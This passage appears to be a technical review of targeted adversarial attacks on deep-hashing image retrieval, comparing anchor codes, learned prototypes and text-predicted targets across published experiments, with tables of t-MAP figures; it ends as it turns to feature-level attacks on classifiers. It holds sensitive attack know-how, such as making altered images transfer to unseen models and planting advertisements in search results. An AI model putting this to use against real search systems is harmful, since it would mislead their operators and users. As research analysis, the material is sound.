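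Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, searched with the anchor code itself instead of an altered image. With 48-bit codes, the anchor code scored 89.0% on the photo collection FLICKR-25K, where ordinary queries scored 80.9% on their own labels. It also scored higher on NUS-WIDE (78.1% against 71.2%) and MS-COCO (64.7% against 63.0%). The advantage therefore comes from the code itself, and the attack only has to move the image's code to it.

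### Why the gain varies

The gain from the set target ranges from 7.6 points on NUS-WIDE to 21.7 on JHMDB. Much of this spread reflects how much room the single exemplar left for improvement. On NUS-WIDE, the single exemplar already reached 81.3%, so at most 18.7 points remained, and the set target gained 40% of them. It gained 48% of the remaining points on ImageNet, 39% on JHMDB and 33% on UCF-101, so these shares are much closer together than the raw gains.

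How much the choice of target matters depends on the hashing model and the scoring rule. The JHMDB model learned each class from only ten clips and performed poorly on ordinary searches, so a random clip represented its class poorly. The perturbation budget also constrained the attack little, so the choice of target could have its full effect. Even with ε = 0.01, the set target reached 51.1% on JHMDB with 32-bit codes, compared with 25.4% on ImageNet.

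Photographs in NUS-WIDE often have several labels, and a result usually counts as correct if it shares at least one label with the target. An unusual beach photograph used as the exemplar can still retrieve plenty of pictures labelled "sky" or "water", so a bad exemplar lowers the attack's score less.

Later retests used only collections with several labels per photograph and found smaller gains. Wang and colleagues ran both attacks as baselines for their own method, as did *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) and Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *DiffHash*. Each cell gives the t-MAP for the single exemplar, then for the set.

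| Retest | Bits | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | 48 | 84.4 / 88.5 | 73.3 / 75.9 | 59.7 / 63.2 |
| *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, 2023 | 64 | 83.0 / 83.9 | 69.1 / 70.9 | 51.7 / 52.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 64 | 52.4 / 52.1 | 42.5 / 43.3 | 28.9 / 29.1 |

In the 2021 retest, the set target was ahead by 3 to 4 points at nearly every code length. Wang and colleagues computed t-MAP over the entire database ranking, while Bai and colleagues used only the top 5,000 results on NUS-WIDE. Over the entire ranking, an unaltered query already had a t-MAP of 55.9% on NUS-WIDE and 63.6% on FLICKR-25K, which leaves less room for attacks to differ. With 48-bit codes, the altered images scored at most 2.2 points below the anchor code used directly as a query, so a stronger attack on the same target could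 have gained very little.

The 2025 results need a different explanation, because both attacks did badly. On NUS-WIDE, neither got beyond 43.3%, from a starting point of 25.5%, while other kinds of attack reached between 64% and 78% on the same model. Both probably stopped too far short of their targets for the choice between them to matter much. With 16-bit codes on FLICKR-25K, the single exemplar did better by 9 points. That could be the empty middle again, as with the cranes, if a vote among photographs with several labels produced a code typical of none of them. It could also be chance, since this is only one experiment.

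None of the three retests included a collection with one label per item, such as ImageNet, so only the original experiments support the double-digit gains. The original NUS-WIDE result does not depend on one hashing method, however. When Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment on a HashNet model, the point-to-set objective again scored higher, 90.5% to 82.7%.

### More examples, and classes the model never learned

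Bai and colleagues repeated the ImageNet and JHMDB attacks with sets of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 examples. Performance was markedly worse with a single example than with any larger set. With three, t-MAP was already above the MAP of ordinary queries at every code length, and most of the gain came from the first few added examples. This is useful to an attacker because the hardest part of using a larger set is finding the examples.

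The early gain is expected from voting. In the 80% example, the anchor code of three members differs from a random member in about 16.8 positions, compared with 20.5 for a single exemplar and 12.8 for an unlimited number of voters. Three voters therefore achieve nearly half of the possible reduction. Going from nine voters to thirteen reduces the difference by less than one position.

A harder test used ten ImageNet classes that were not in the hashing model's training data. This is realistic, since an attacker may have downloaded a model without knowing what it was trained on. The network was not trained to give these classes compact codes, and the attack did much worse. With nine examples and 48 bits, t-MAP was 55.1%, compared with 82.3% for classes in the training data.

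| Examples in the set | 16 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.67 | 46.34 | 48.91 | 48.27 |
| 7 | 34.77 | 50.92 | 51.68 | 49.18 |
| 9 | 37.34 | 54.13 | 55.12 | 52.17 |
| 11 | 38.00 | 54.05 | 56.93 | 54.12 |

As Bai and colleagues argue, the attack's success on new classes suggests that the network has learned features general enough to put similar pictures near each other even when their class is new to it. But the members of a new class probably agree on fewer bits, which would explain why the sixth to eleventh examples still added 8 points at 48 bits. When 95% of a class agree on a bit, a majority vote of five examples is almost never wrong, but when only 70% agree, the vote is wrong 16% of the time with five examples and 8% of the time with eleven.

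This test used no set smaller than five examples, so it does not measure how much a set gains over a single example on unfamiliar classes. Based on the voting argument, the gain should be substantial if the class has a usable center.

### A random exemplar is a weak opponent

The baseline picks its exemplar without comparing the candidates, which an attacker with nine cat photographs would have no reason to do. The attacker could hash all nine and aim at the code with the smallest average distance to the other eight. Bai and colleagues did not try this, so their results combine two advantages of using the set, which are that it avoids outliers and that it produces a code more typical than any real member's.

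In the 80% example, the most central of nine members would differ from a random member of the class in about 18 positions, compared with 20.5 for a random exemplar and 13.6 for the anchor code. Choosing this member would therefore recover roughly a third of the anchor code's advantage over a random exemplar. The share could be larger in a real class, where an outlier tends to be wrong on many bits at once and is easier to spot. The measured gains are best read as an upper estimate of what averaging adds for an attacker who already chooses exemplars carefully.

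Bai and colleagues also used only 100 queries per collection and give no margins of error. If individual query scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 100 would have a standard error of 3 points, and the difference between two such averages, treated as independent, would have a standard error of about 4. The gains on ImageNet and the video collections are far larger than that. The NUS-WIDE gain is less than twice that standard error, but it recurred at all four code lengths and on the HashNet model, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

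The nine examples came from the same database that the attacked query searched. This is harmless on ImageNet, where each class has roughly 1,300 images. JHMDB has only about 24 clips per class, so more than a third of the correct results could be clips that the attack had aimed at. This may distort the results only slightly, since in the 80% example the nine examples are only about one position closer to the anchor code than other members of the class. Still, examples from outside the database would have tested target generalisation more cleanly, and many real attackers would have to use such examples.

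The main experiments also computed and tested each attack on the same model. They show that a set target improves target generalisation when the attacker has full access, but they did not test whether the attacks transfer to other models. When Wang and colleagues later tried DHTA's images on other networks, the images had almost no effect.

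## Learning a class code that also keeps away from other classes

Bai and colleagues use only examples of cats to find an anchor code for "cat". Wang and colleagues object that this leaves out what separates the class from the others. A search ranks the whole database, so a good target code has to be close to the cats and farther from everything else.

These two aims can conflict. Suppose 60% of cat photographs have +1 at some position, but so do 90% of all other photographs. The majority vote gives +1, which brings the query closer to the other photographs than to the cats. Choosing −1 would match only 40% of the cats but just 10% of the rest, so the cats would rank higher.

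If every photograph has one label, a well-trained hashing model gives each class a compact group of codes, and bits like this should be rare. They are likely to be more common when photographs have several labels. The code for a picture labelled "cat", "sofa" and "person" is a compromise between the three classes, so a vote among nine such pictures may select bits typical of living rooms.

Wang and colleagues therefore wrote the attacker's goal with two sums:

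minimise Σ d(h′, hᵢ) − Σ d(h′, hⱼ).

Here h′ is the altered image's hash code, the first sum covers images relevant to the target, and the second covers all the others. The attack, ProS-GAN (prototype-supervised adversarial network), uses one neural network to learn a code for the target and another to alter the image so that its hash code matches the learned one.

### Training the prototype

The first network, PrototypeNet, takes a list of 0s and 1s that marks the target class or classes, and outputs K numbers whose signs form the prototype code. It uses images only in training, when it learns from the hash codes that the attacked model gives to thousands of labelled images. An image counts as relevant if it shares at least one label with the target.

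The main part of the training loss is a pairwise likelihood. For a prototype code h and an image's code b, it defines the probability that the image is relevant as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Ω)), with Ω = h·b / 2.

Since h·b = K − 2d, Ω equals K/2 − d, so the probability depends only on the Hamming distance d. Each relevant image adds −log p to the loss, and each irrelevant one adds −log(1 − p). For 32-bit codes, this gives:

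| Hamming distance | Probability of relevance | Loss if relevant | Loss if irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.02 |

The loss pulls relevant images to within 16 positions of the prototype and pushes the others beyond 16. An image a few positions on the correct side of that threshold adds almost nothing to the loss, while one on the wrong side adds about 1 for every further position. The images that are hardest to place therefore influence the prototype most, whereas a majority vote counts every example equally.

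The loss has two other terms. One pushes the K outputs towards +1 or −1, so that rounding them changes little. The other requires the network to recover the target's labels from one of its inner layers, which keeps class information in that layer for the second network to use.

Later attacks on systems that search across images and text also used learned codes. Examples include *Targeted Adversarial Attack Against Deep Cross-Modal Hashing Retrieval* and *Primary Code Guided Targeted Attack against Cross-modal Hashing Retrieval* (2024).

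### The generator

DHTA computes each altered image from scratch over about 2,000 steps. ProS-GAN instead trains a generator, a network that takes an original image and PrototypeNet's inner representation of the target and produces the altered image in one pass. The generator's loss has three parts:

- a distance to the prototype code, 1 − (1/K) h·f(x′), which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for the opposite code;
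- a penalty on the squared difference between the altered image and the original;
- a score from a third network, the discriminator.

The discriminator has one output for each class and one more for "fake". It learns to sort real images into their own classes and to mark altered images as fakes of the target class. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator assigns to the target class without marking them as fake.

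The generator's loss restrains the size of the changes only through a penalty, whereas DHTA sets a fixed limit of 8 levels. Wang and colleagues chose the penalty's weight separately for each collection. A heavier penalty gave smaller changes and a lower t-MAP.

On NUS-WIDE, the trained generator needed 0.005 seconds per image, compared with 5.6 seconds for DHTA, but training it takes a few hours. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*, spread that time over their test images and got about 5 seconds per image for ProS-GAN and 0.6 for DHTA. The generator therefore saves time only for an attacker with many images to alter.

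### Searching with the target codes themselves

ProS-GAN and DHTA use different targets and alter images differently, so either difference could explain a higher t-MAP for ProS-GAN. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues used the prototype codes and anchor codes themselves as queries. A code's t-MAP measures the quality of the target, and the gap between it and the attack's t-MAP is how much the attack loses by not matching the code exactly.

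The attacked models used VGG-11 networks and a hashing method called DPSH. All figures are t-MAP in percent.

| Collection | Bits | Unaltered query | Anchor code | DHTA | Prototype code | ProS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 32 | 63.49 | 88.68 | 88.35 | 92.91 | 91.10 |
| NUS-WIDE | 32 | 55.67 | 78.40 | 75.65 | 81.34 | 78.25 |
| MS-COCO | 24 | 42.60 | 63.14 | 61.90 | 71.30 | 71.28 |
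| MS-COCO | 32 | 42.67 | 64.41 | 63.22 | 71.93 | 71.65 |

The prototype was the better code in every row of the table and at the code lengths the table omits. It led by 3 to 4 points on NUS-WIDE, 4 to 5 on FLICKR-25K and 5 to 8 on MS-COCO.

On MS-COCO, both attacks came close to their targets. With 24-bit codes, ProS-GAN beat DHTA by 9.38 points. The better target accounts for 8.16 of those points, and the closer match accounts for the other 1.22.

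On NUS-WIDE, both attacks scored about 3 points below their target codes. ProS-GAN's images scored slightly lower than the anchor code did as a query, so an attack that matched the anchor code perfectly would have done just as well. The same was true at three of four code lengths when Wang and colleagues attacked HashNet models. The prototype code still scored 2 to 4 points higher than the anchor code on those models, so its advantage does not depend on DPSH.

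### How much comes from larger changes

ProS-GAN also altered the images more than DHTA did. Wang and colleagues measured the change as the square root of the mean squared difference, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. On NUS-WIDE it was 0.0187 for ProS-GAN and 0.0080 for DHTA, or roughly 5 and 2 levels out of 255.

They also ran DHTA with a different optimiser, which took 100 steps of one level each. It kept the 8-level limit but made larger changes on average. Each cell gives the typical change in hundredths, then the t-MAP for 32-bit codes.

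| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHTA, standard | 0.84 / 88.35 | 0.80 / 75.65 | 0.63 / 63.22 |
| DHTA, larger changes | 2.46 / 88.65 | 2.57 / 77.26 | 2.56 / 64.50 |
| ProS-GAN | 2.23 / 91.10 | 1.87 / 78.25 | 1.86 / 71.65 |

On NUS-WIDE, the larger changes reduced ProS-GAN's lead from 2.6 points to 1.0. On MS-COCO, the lead shrank only from 8.4 points to 7.2. DHTA's images already scored as high as the anchor code itself on both MS-COCO (64.41) and FLICKR-25K, so only a better target could have helped DHTA much on those two collections. Most of ProS-GAN's lead there therefore comes from the prototype. On NUS-WIDE, the prototype was a better code, but ProS-GAN gained little from it because its images did not match the prototype closely enough.

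### Better because it avoids other classes, or because it uses more data?

The prototype also has the advantage of drawing on more data than the anchor code. PrototypeNet learned from 5,000 labelled images on FLICKR-25K and about 10,000 on each of the other two collections. DHTA uses nine examples, which may be a poor sample when photographs have several labels.

Wang and colleagues did not report a majority vote over every relevant training image, which would show how much of the prototype's lead comes from the extra data. They did train a version of ProS-GAN without the distance to the prototype code, and its t-MAP was far lower. That version had no target hash code, so the result shows only that the generator needs one. Wang and colleagues concluded that the prototype determines the attack's performance, but they did not train the same generator to match anchor codes, which would have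 tested whether it needs the prototype code in particular.

If the prototype does keep away from other classes, images aimed at it should also lose more of the results for their own class. Experiments by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) allow a rough check because they compare DHTA with THA, an attack from *Targeted Attack and Defense for Deep Hashing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) that also learns a prototype code but minimises the distance to it directly. When both attacks used the same 20-step optimiser on 32-bit models, THA's images kept more of their own class's results than DHTA's on all three collections. On FLICKR-25K, they scored 40.7% for their own class, compared with 34.2% for DHTA's. In another test on NUS-WIDE, with different hashing methods and the attacks' usual settings, THA's images kept less than DHTA's for four of the six methods. These results do not consistently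 show that the learned code keeps queries further from their original class.

### A retest in which the prototype failed

Liu and colleagues group ProS-GAN and THA together as attacks that rely on label-based codes and generative models. Comparing the two is still useful because THA comes closer to testing the prototype without ProS-GAN's generator. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, which shares two authors with the ProS-GAN paper, retested both attacks on a different hashing model and repeated the searches with target codes. These are its t-MAP figures for 32-bit codes, with the two learned prototypes' scores in one column.

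| Collection | Anchor code | Two prototype codes | DHTA | THA | ProS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 83.56 | 86.88, 87.86 | 83.51 | 87.84 | 66.44 |
| NUS-WIDE | 70.85 | 73.20, 73.44 | 70.92 | 72.98 | 74.29 |
| MS-COCO | 53.57 | 36.19, 49.74 | 53.38 | 52.88 | 33.30 |

On FLICKR-25K, both prototypes beat the anchor code by more than 3 points, and THA beat DHTA by a similar margin. ProS-GAN scored about 20 points below either prototype, so its generator must have caused the lower score.

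On MS-COCO, where the prototype had done best in the original experiments, both learned codes were worse than the anchor code at every length. At 64 bits, THA's learned code scored 37.6% and DHTA's anchor code 52.3%. The retest's explanation is that networks that learn such codes are sensitive to their settings, and that PrototypeNet struggles to fit images with several labels, such as those in MS-COCO, which has 80 classes. But learned codes were supposed to help most with images that have several labels.

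A learned prototype can therefore be a better target than a vote among nine examples, but it is less dependable. On FLICKR-25K, THA beat DHTA by 3 to 4 points at all four code lengths. On NUS-WIDE, it ranged from 0.6 points worse to 2.9 points better. Its 5 to 8 point advantage on MS-COCO depended on training that worked less well on another model. An attacker can check for this failure before altering any images by searching a labelled collection with both codes and keeping the better one.

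### Transfer to other networks

ProS-GAN's advantage over DHTA was largest when Wang and colleagues tested the altered images on a different type of network. ProS-GAN images computed on an AlexNet model with 32-bit codes raised t-MAP on a VGG-11 model with 12-bit codes from 55.51% for unaltered queries to 64.35%, a gain of 8.84 points, compared with 0.47 points for DHTA's images. The table gives the t-MAP on NUS-WIDE when both models used 32-bit codes.

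| Surrogate → tested model | Unaltered query | DHTA | ProS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → VGG-11 | 55.67 | 56.98 | 65.94 |
| AlexNet → ResNet18 | 53.28 | 52.54 | 63.12 |
| VGG-11 → AlexNet | 54.45 | 55.24 | 61.84 |
| VGG-11 → ResNet18 | 53.28 | 54.16 | 63.52 |
| ResNet18 → AlexNet | 54.45 | 54.46 | 58.89 |
| ResNet18 → VGG-11 | 55.67 | 55.41 | 59.76 |

ProS-GAN gained between 4 and 10 points, while DHTA never gained more than 1.3. Even so, ProS-GAN's images lost much of their effect when used against a different model. Images computed on AlexNet gained 10.3 points against VGG-11, compared with 22.6 for an attack computed directly on VGG-11.

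The prototype code may mean nothing on the second model, because hashing models trained separately can use their bits in unrelated ways. The attack transfers through the change to the image. DHTA's results fit this, because its images transferred well between AlexNet models with different code lengths. Images computed on the 32-bit model reached 68.3% on the 12-bit model, compared with 71.1% for a direct attack. They probably transferred well because the two AlexNets respond to similar visual features.

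Other parts of ProS-GAN could explain its better transfer. Its changes to the image were more than twice as large as DHTA's. Its generator also learned from thousands of images, which may favour patterns that suggest the target class in general over adjustments that work only on one network. The generator must also make the discriminator assign the altered image to the target class, which resembles computing an attack on several surrogates at once.

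The prototype may also have contributed, if matching it requires the image to show more of the class's distinctive features. But the transfer table doesn't include DHTA with larger changes or a generator aimed at anchor codes, so the prototype's share of the gain is unknown.

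## Transfer between retrieval models

A class code copied from one hashing model usually doesn't represent the same class in another. Most hashing models learn from the distances between codes, and many different sets of codes have the same distances. Suppose a model gives cats the code ++−− and dogs +−−+, which differ in two positions. If we flip the first bit of every code and then swap the second and third bits, cats become −−+− and dogs −−−+. The distance between every pair of codes stays the same, so all searches return the same results. There are 384 such relabellings of a 4-bit code, and training does not favour any of them.

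Engineers meet the same problem when they upgrade a search engine. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) explain that a new model's embeddings cannot be compared directly with the old model's, so the operator must reprocess every stored image. They found that training the new model to imitate the old embeddings was not enough. *Binary Embedding-based Retrieval at Tencent* (2023) describes another approach, in which a separate module is trained to translate embeddings from different models into a common space.

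An attack can still transfer, because the second model computes its own code for the altered image. Transfer depends on whether that model also detects cat features in the altered dog photograph.

### When two models do share their codes

Some hashing models do have matching class codes. *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced CSQ, a method that fixes a code for each class before training. The codes are rows of a Hadamard matrix, any two of which differ in exactly half of their positions. The algorithm assigns the rows to classes in order, so two networks trained on the same list of classes start with the same codes.

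Two CSQ models may not assign the same code to the same class. *Instance-weighted Central Similarity for Multi-label Image Retrieval* (2021) describes drawing the rows of the Hadamard matrix at random, and Yuan and colleagues use random bits when there are more than 2K classes for K-bit codes. For a photograph with several labels, CSQ takes a majority vote over the labels' codes and fills tied bits at random. With two labels, half of the bits tie, so two models would disagree on a quarter of the bits on average, even if they used the same class codes.

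In *Once and for All*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained four CSQ models on photographs of faces and found that their codes had almost the same overall centre. They inferred that an attack aimed at a class's centre on one model should also work on another. Their experiments only pushed images away from centres, and the results gave the idea mixed support. A perturbation computed on a ResNet50 network with CSQ lowered the search score (MAP) of a VGG16 network with CSQ from 89.5% to 46.7%. It also lowered the score of a VGG16 network with HashNet, which has no preset codes, from 54.8% to 23.4%, a slightly larger drop in relative terms.

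AdvHash, an adversarial patch, lowered the score on ResNet34 from 91.1% to 8.6% when its target was set to the opposite of the original class's centre. On ResNet50, the same patch left the score at 89.2%. Both networks used CSQ, so matching codes did not make the patch transfer. They may still help indirectly, because each bit splits the classes into the same two groups on both models, and the networks may learn similar features to tell those groups apart.

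### Most hash codes have no images nearby

*You See What I Want You to See* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) studies an attacker who places altered images in the database, for example to show people free advertisements. Hamming distance is symmetric, so an advertisement that retrieves cats when used as a query will also appear when someone searches with a picture of a cat. The attack targets a single image from each class.

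They assumed a search engine that returns every image whose code differs from the query's in at most 5 positions, and counted an attack as successful if the altered image retrieved at least 10 images of the target class. In a first test on ImageNet, they created altered images using ResNet152 and tried them on ResNet50. Fewer than 1% of the attacks transferred, compared with around 10% for similar attacks on classifiers.

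A classifier has to give every image one of its labels, but an image's hash code can be far from every code in the database. In an idealised case with 100 classes and one 64-bit code per class, only about one in 22 billion possible codes is within 5 bits of a class's code. This emptiness also defeats targeted attacks that can query the model. Xiao and Wang's adaptation of a query-based attack to hashing spoiled at least 98% of searches but reached a chosen class at most 0.7% of the time. Once an image's code lands in an empty region, the search returns nothing that could guide the next attempt.

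The main experiment used six HashNet models, which gives 30 combinations of surrogate and tested model. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 32 levels, twice today's usual limit. Xiao and Wang divided the pairs of original and target images into "vulnerable" pairs, whose hash codes on the surrogate differed in at most 18 positions, and normal pairs. The table gives average success rates on the other models, in percent.

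| Attack | Vulnerable pairs | Normal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, a standard attack | 11.05 | 0.52 |
| With varied inputs | 11.33 | 0.55 |
| With varied inputs and momentum | 11.61 | 0.87 |
| Matching intermediate features | 9.22 | 0.22 |
| NAG, Xiao and Wang's attack | 16.85 | 1.82 |

NAG searches for an altered image that still retrieves the target after random noise is added. It succeeded about 1.5 times as often as PGD on vulnerable pairs and 3.5 times as often on normal ones. Choosing a nearby target helped much more, raising PGD's success rate 21-fold, while varying the inputs added almost nothing.

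This is the only comparison in the experiment in which the target changes, and it compares easy targets with hard ones rather than different ways of representing one class. Choosing an easy target is useful to an advertiser who will accept any popular category. A beer advertisement, for example, was closest to "lotion", probably because both show bottles. The choice does not help an attacker who needs one particular class.

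Results on the vulnerable pairs may also make the attacks look more effective than they are, because some pairs may have already matched on the second model without any attack. Xiao and Wang give no success rate for unaltered images on that model. A weak one-step attack computed on DenseNet161 succeeded on 7.9% of vulnerable pairs on DenseNet161 itself but on 12.9% on ResNet34.

Xiao and Wang did not try a set target. On the second model, their altered images were still an average of about 16 positions from the target for vulnerable pairs and 25 for normal ones. In the earlier example where 80% of a class agree on each bit, replacing a random exemplar with an anchor code reduced the distance by about 7 positions. Even if that full reduction carried over to the second model, it would rarely bring a normal pair within 5 positions of the target. The smaller improvement would still show up in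 a score such as t-MAP, which is based on a ranking of the whole database.

### An improved anchor code as one change among several

In *Targeted Transferable Attack against Deep Hashing Retrieval*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present TTA-GAN, a transfer attack that iteratively improves the anchor code so that it better represents the target label. They report that this helps both on the attacked model and on other models.

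TTA-GAN also trains a generator to produce the altered images, varies those images to reduce overfitting to the surrogate, and has a version that uses several surrogates. Any of these could improve transfer without a better code. An attacker using several surrogates also needs a separate anchor code for each, because the models use their bits differently. If the complete attack transferred better than DHTA, Bai and colleagues' anchor-code attack, that would therefore not show how much the new code contributes. Measuring its contribution would require changing only the code and keeping the generator, the image variations and the surrogates the same.

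### HUANG: a learned target and a diffusion model

*HUANG* (Huang and Shen, 2025) replaced the generator with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. Such a model has learned what photographs generally look like, and this image prior could favour changes that other networks also respond to.

The target consists of the hash code of a single target image and a vector that Huang and Shen call the target semantic, which combines features of that image with its label. A learned prototype code, trained in much the same way as ProS-GAN's, helps shape this vector. HUANG therefore combines a single-exemplar target with a learned class representation.

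Huang and Shen describe the setting as black-box but do not name a surrogate. The older attacks' scores look like transfer results. On FLICKR-25K, DHTA raised t-MAP on a 32-bit DPSH model from 55.9% to only 57.2%, whereas it reached 88% when Wang and colleagues attacked such a model directly. The next table gives the main results for 32-bit DPSH models and the full ablation, in which Huang and Shen removed one part of HUANG at a time. SAAT is the attack from *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*.

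| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered query | 55.91 | 46.39 | 35.61 |
| DHTA | 57.21 | 48.42 | 39.49 |
| ProS-GAN | 58.17 | 48.87 | 42.62 |
| SAAT | 63.07 | 51.28 | 45.68 |
| HUANG, complete | 78.15 | 63.49 | 55.90 |
| Without target adaptation (prototype code and label reconstruction) | 75.40 | 62.85 | 54.16 |
| Without target fusion (combining image and label) | 72.55 | 60.14 | 52.97 |
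| Without the target semantic | 65.85 | 54.72 | 45.77 |
| Without the residual image | 69.42 | 57.88 | 47.28 |
| Without the adversarial perturbation | 61.74 | 50.06 | 41.52 |

Removing the module that learns the prototype code lowered the score by only 0.6 to 2.8 points, while removing the whole target semantic lowered it by 9 to 12. Removing the residual image, which keeps the result close to the original photograph, lowered it by 6 to 9.

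The result for the target semantic is the best evidence in this experiment that a richer target helps. In Huang and Shen's equations, the attack without the target semantic still aims at the target image's hash code and still uses the diffusion model. But comparing the altered image with the target semantic requires passing the image through an additional network, which may act as a second surrogate. The difference of 9 to 12 points therefore cannot be attributed to the richer target alone.

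Comparing HUANG with EmbSTar gives a rough idea of what the diffusion model adds. EmbSTar, which Huang and Shen present in *Efficient Multi-branch Black-box Semantic-aware Targeted Attack Against Deep Hashing Retrieval*, uses the same two target modules with a conventional generator. HUANG scored higher in every test across three hashing methods, three collections and four code lengths, but only by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The diffusion model therefore seems to explain little of HUANG's lead over older attacks. The comparison is imperfect because EmbSTar also queries the attacked model and trains a copy of it to use as the surrogate.

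HUANG's own transfer table covers only changes in code length. On NUS-WIDE, its images averaged 64.4% on models with the same code length and 61.0% on models with a different one. SAAT's average fell from 50.9% to 44.8%, slightly below the score of unaltered queries.

### DiffHash: a target predicted from text

DiffHash, the 2025 attack by Liu and colleagues, also uses a diffusion model, but takes its target from a text description of the target image. A vision-language model writes the description in five sentences, and a small network, HashAlignNet, predicts a hash code from it. Liu and colleagues trained HashAlignNet on 5,000 images from each collection, partly by penalising every difference between the predicted code and the image's real one.

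This target starts from one image, but it may work more like a set target. If many training photographs have nearly the same description, the prediction with the fewest errors takes the majority value at each position, which gives the anchor code of all the photographs that fit the description. Details that the text leaves out, such as unusual lighting, would affect this code less than they affect a single exemplar's code.

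The ablation removes HashAlignNet under every combination of the attack's three objectives, which are to move the image towards the target code, keep it close to the original, and keep the diffusion model's attention stable. The figures are t-MAP in percent.

| Objectives used | With HashAlignNet | Without HashAlignNet |
|---|---|---|
| Target code only | 42.35 | 12.63 |
| Closeness only | 1.67 | 0 |
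| Attention only | 1.67 | 0 |
| Target code and closeness | 59.45 | 11.79 |
| Target code and attention | 66.80 | 14.11 |
| Closeness and attention | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 82.10 | 22.16 |

With all three objectives in place, removing HashAlignNet lowered the score by 60 points. But Liu and colleagues do not say what target the attack uses without the network, so the drop could come from having no usable target. The ablation does not compare the text-based code with the target image's own code or with an anchor code. It does show that the objectives for the image matter a great deal, since adding them nearly doubled the score while the target stayed the same.

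### A comparison in which only the target changes

Liu and colleagues' transfer test includes two attacks from Bai and colleagues, P2P and DHTA, only as baselines for DiffHash. Because these two attacks differ only in their target, the test also compares targets. The surrogate was presumably Liu and colleagues' main model, a ResNet-50 with CSQ. They do not name the image collection.

| Attack | Target | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-11 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
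|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered query | none | 8.55 | 7.93 | 7.71 | 6.74 | 8.65 |
| P2P | single exemplar | 10.13 | 9.69 | 9.79 | 9.43 | 10.20 |
| DHTA | anchor code | 11.09 | 10.57 | 12.16 | 10.70 | 12.11 |
| THA | learned prototype | 38.95 | 36.64 | 33.34 | 37.40 | 35.20 |
| ProS-GAN | learned prototype | 49.12 | 45.23 | 42.21 | 45.24 | 43.36 |
| PTA | no class code | 48.58 | 46.46 | 45.34 | 45.48 | 42.19 |
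| HUANG | image code and target semantic | 34.13 | 42.66 | 51.37 | 49.28 | 50.46 |
| DiffHash | code predicted from text | 65.34 | 65.11 | 67.34 | 61.13 | 62.24 |

The anchor code did better than the single exemplar on all five networks, by 0.9 to 2.4 points and by 1.5 on average. That is large relative to the exemplar's average gain over unaltered queries, 1.9 points. But both attacks transferred so poorly that the choice between them made little practical difference. The anchor code might help more in an attack that transfers well, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

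The other attacks scored 25 to 53 points above DHTA on average. Learned prototypes cannot explain all of this gap, because PTA did about as well as ProS-GAN without any class code. PTA instead optimizes the target class's ranking in a search of part of the database. It also has no trained generator, so good transfer does not require one. THA and ProS-GAN both aim at learned prototypes, but ProS-GAN averaged 9 points more than THA.

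DiffHash led HUANG by 19 points on average. Liu and colleagues attribute the lead to the detail in the text descriptions, but the two attacks also use different diffusion models and apply different objectives to the image.

The older attacks' scores also vary widely between studies. ProS-GAN averaged 37 points above unaltered queries here, compared with 4 to 10 in Wang and colleagues' own transfer test on NUS-WIDE. In Huang and Shen's experiments, it gained less than 4 points on a 32-bit CSQ model for the same collection. These differences between test set-ups far exceed the 1.5 points gained from the anchor code, so scores from separate studies cannot show which target transfers best. A direct test would use one strong attack, such as DiffHash, with the target image's own code, an anchor code and the text-based code, and evaluate all the results on the same unseen networks.

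## Image classifiers: from one target image to the features of a class

An attacker can target a classifier's label directly, but in the late 2010s such attacks almost never transferred between networks trained on ImageNet. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) instead tried targeting the internal features that a network computes for one photograph of the target class. Over the next two years, other attacks replaced the photograph with fuller descriptions of the class, and the best transfer rates between ImageNet classifiers rose from about 2% to about 80%. Better targets explain only part of that rise, because the attacks also changed in other ways.

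### Matching one photograph

Networks trained on similar photographs seem to learn similar features in their middle layers, while their last layers turn these features into decisions that vary more from model to model. If a dog photograph acquires the middle-layer features of an aeroplane on the surrogate, it may therefore acquire them on other networks too. The 2019 attack, called the Activation Attack, minimises

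‖f_L(x′) − f_L(t)‖₂,

where t is the target photograph and f_L(x) is the list of values that layer L of the surrogate outputs for image x. This is essentially the objective of Sabour and colleagues, but Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layer for its transfer. They ran the attack from layers throughout the surrogate and kept the one that worked best on a second network. The ranking of the layers hardly depended on which second network they used, so an attacker can find a good layer using only their own models.

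The attacker keeps 20 random examples of each class for ImageNet and 100 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The target photograph is the example from the target class whose features are farthest from those of the source image. With the dog at 12 and the cats at 1, 3 and 8, the attack would pick the cat at 1. This rule avoids outliers that lie near the source, but it favours outliers on the far side of the class.

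The table gives the percentage of altered images that ResNet-50 assigned to the chosen class. The attacks could change each colour value by up to about 18 levels. The label attack follows the cross-entropy loss with momentum, so each step also uses earlier gradients.

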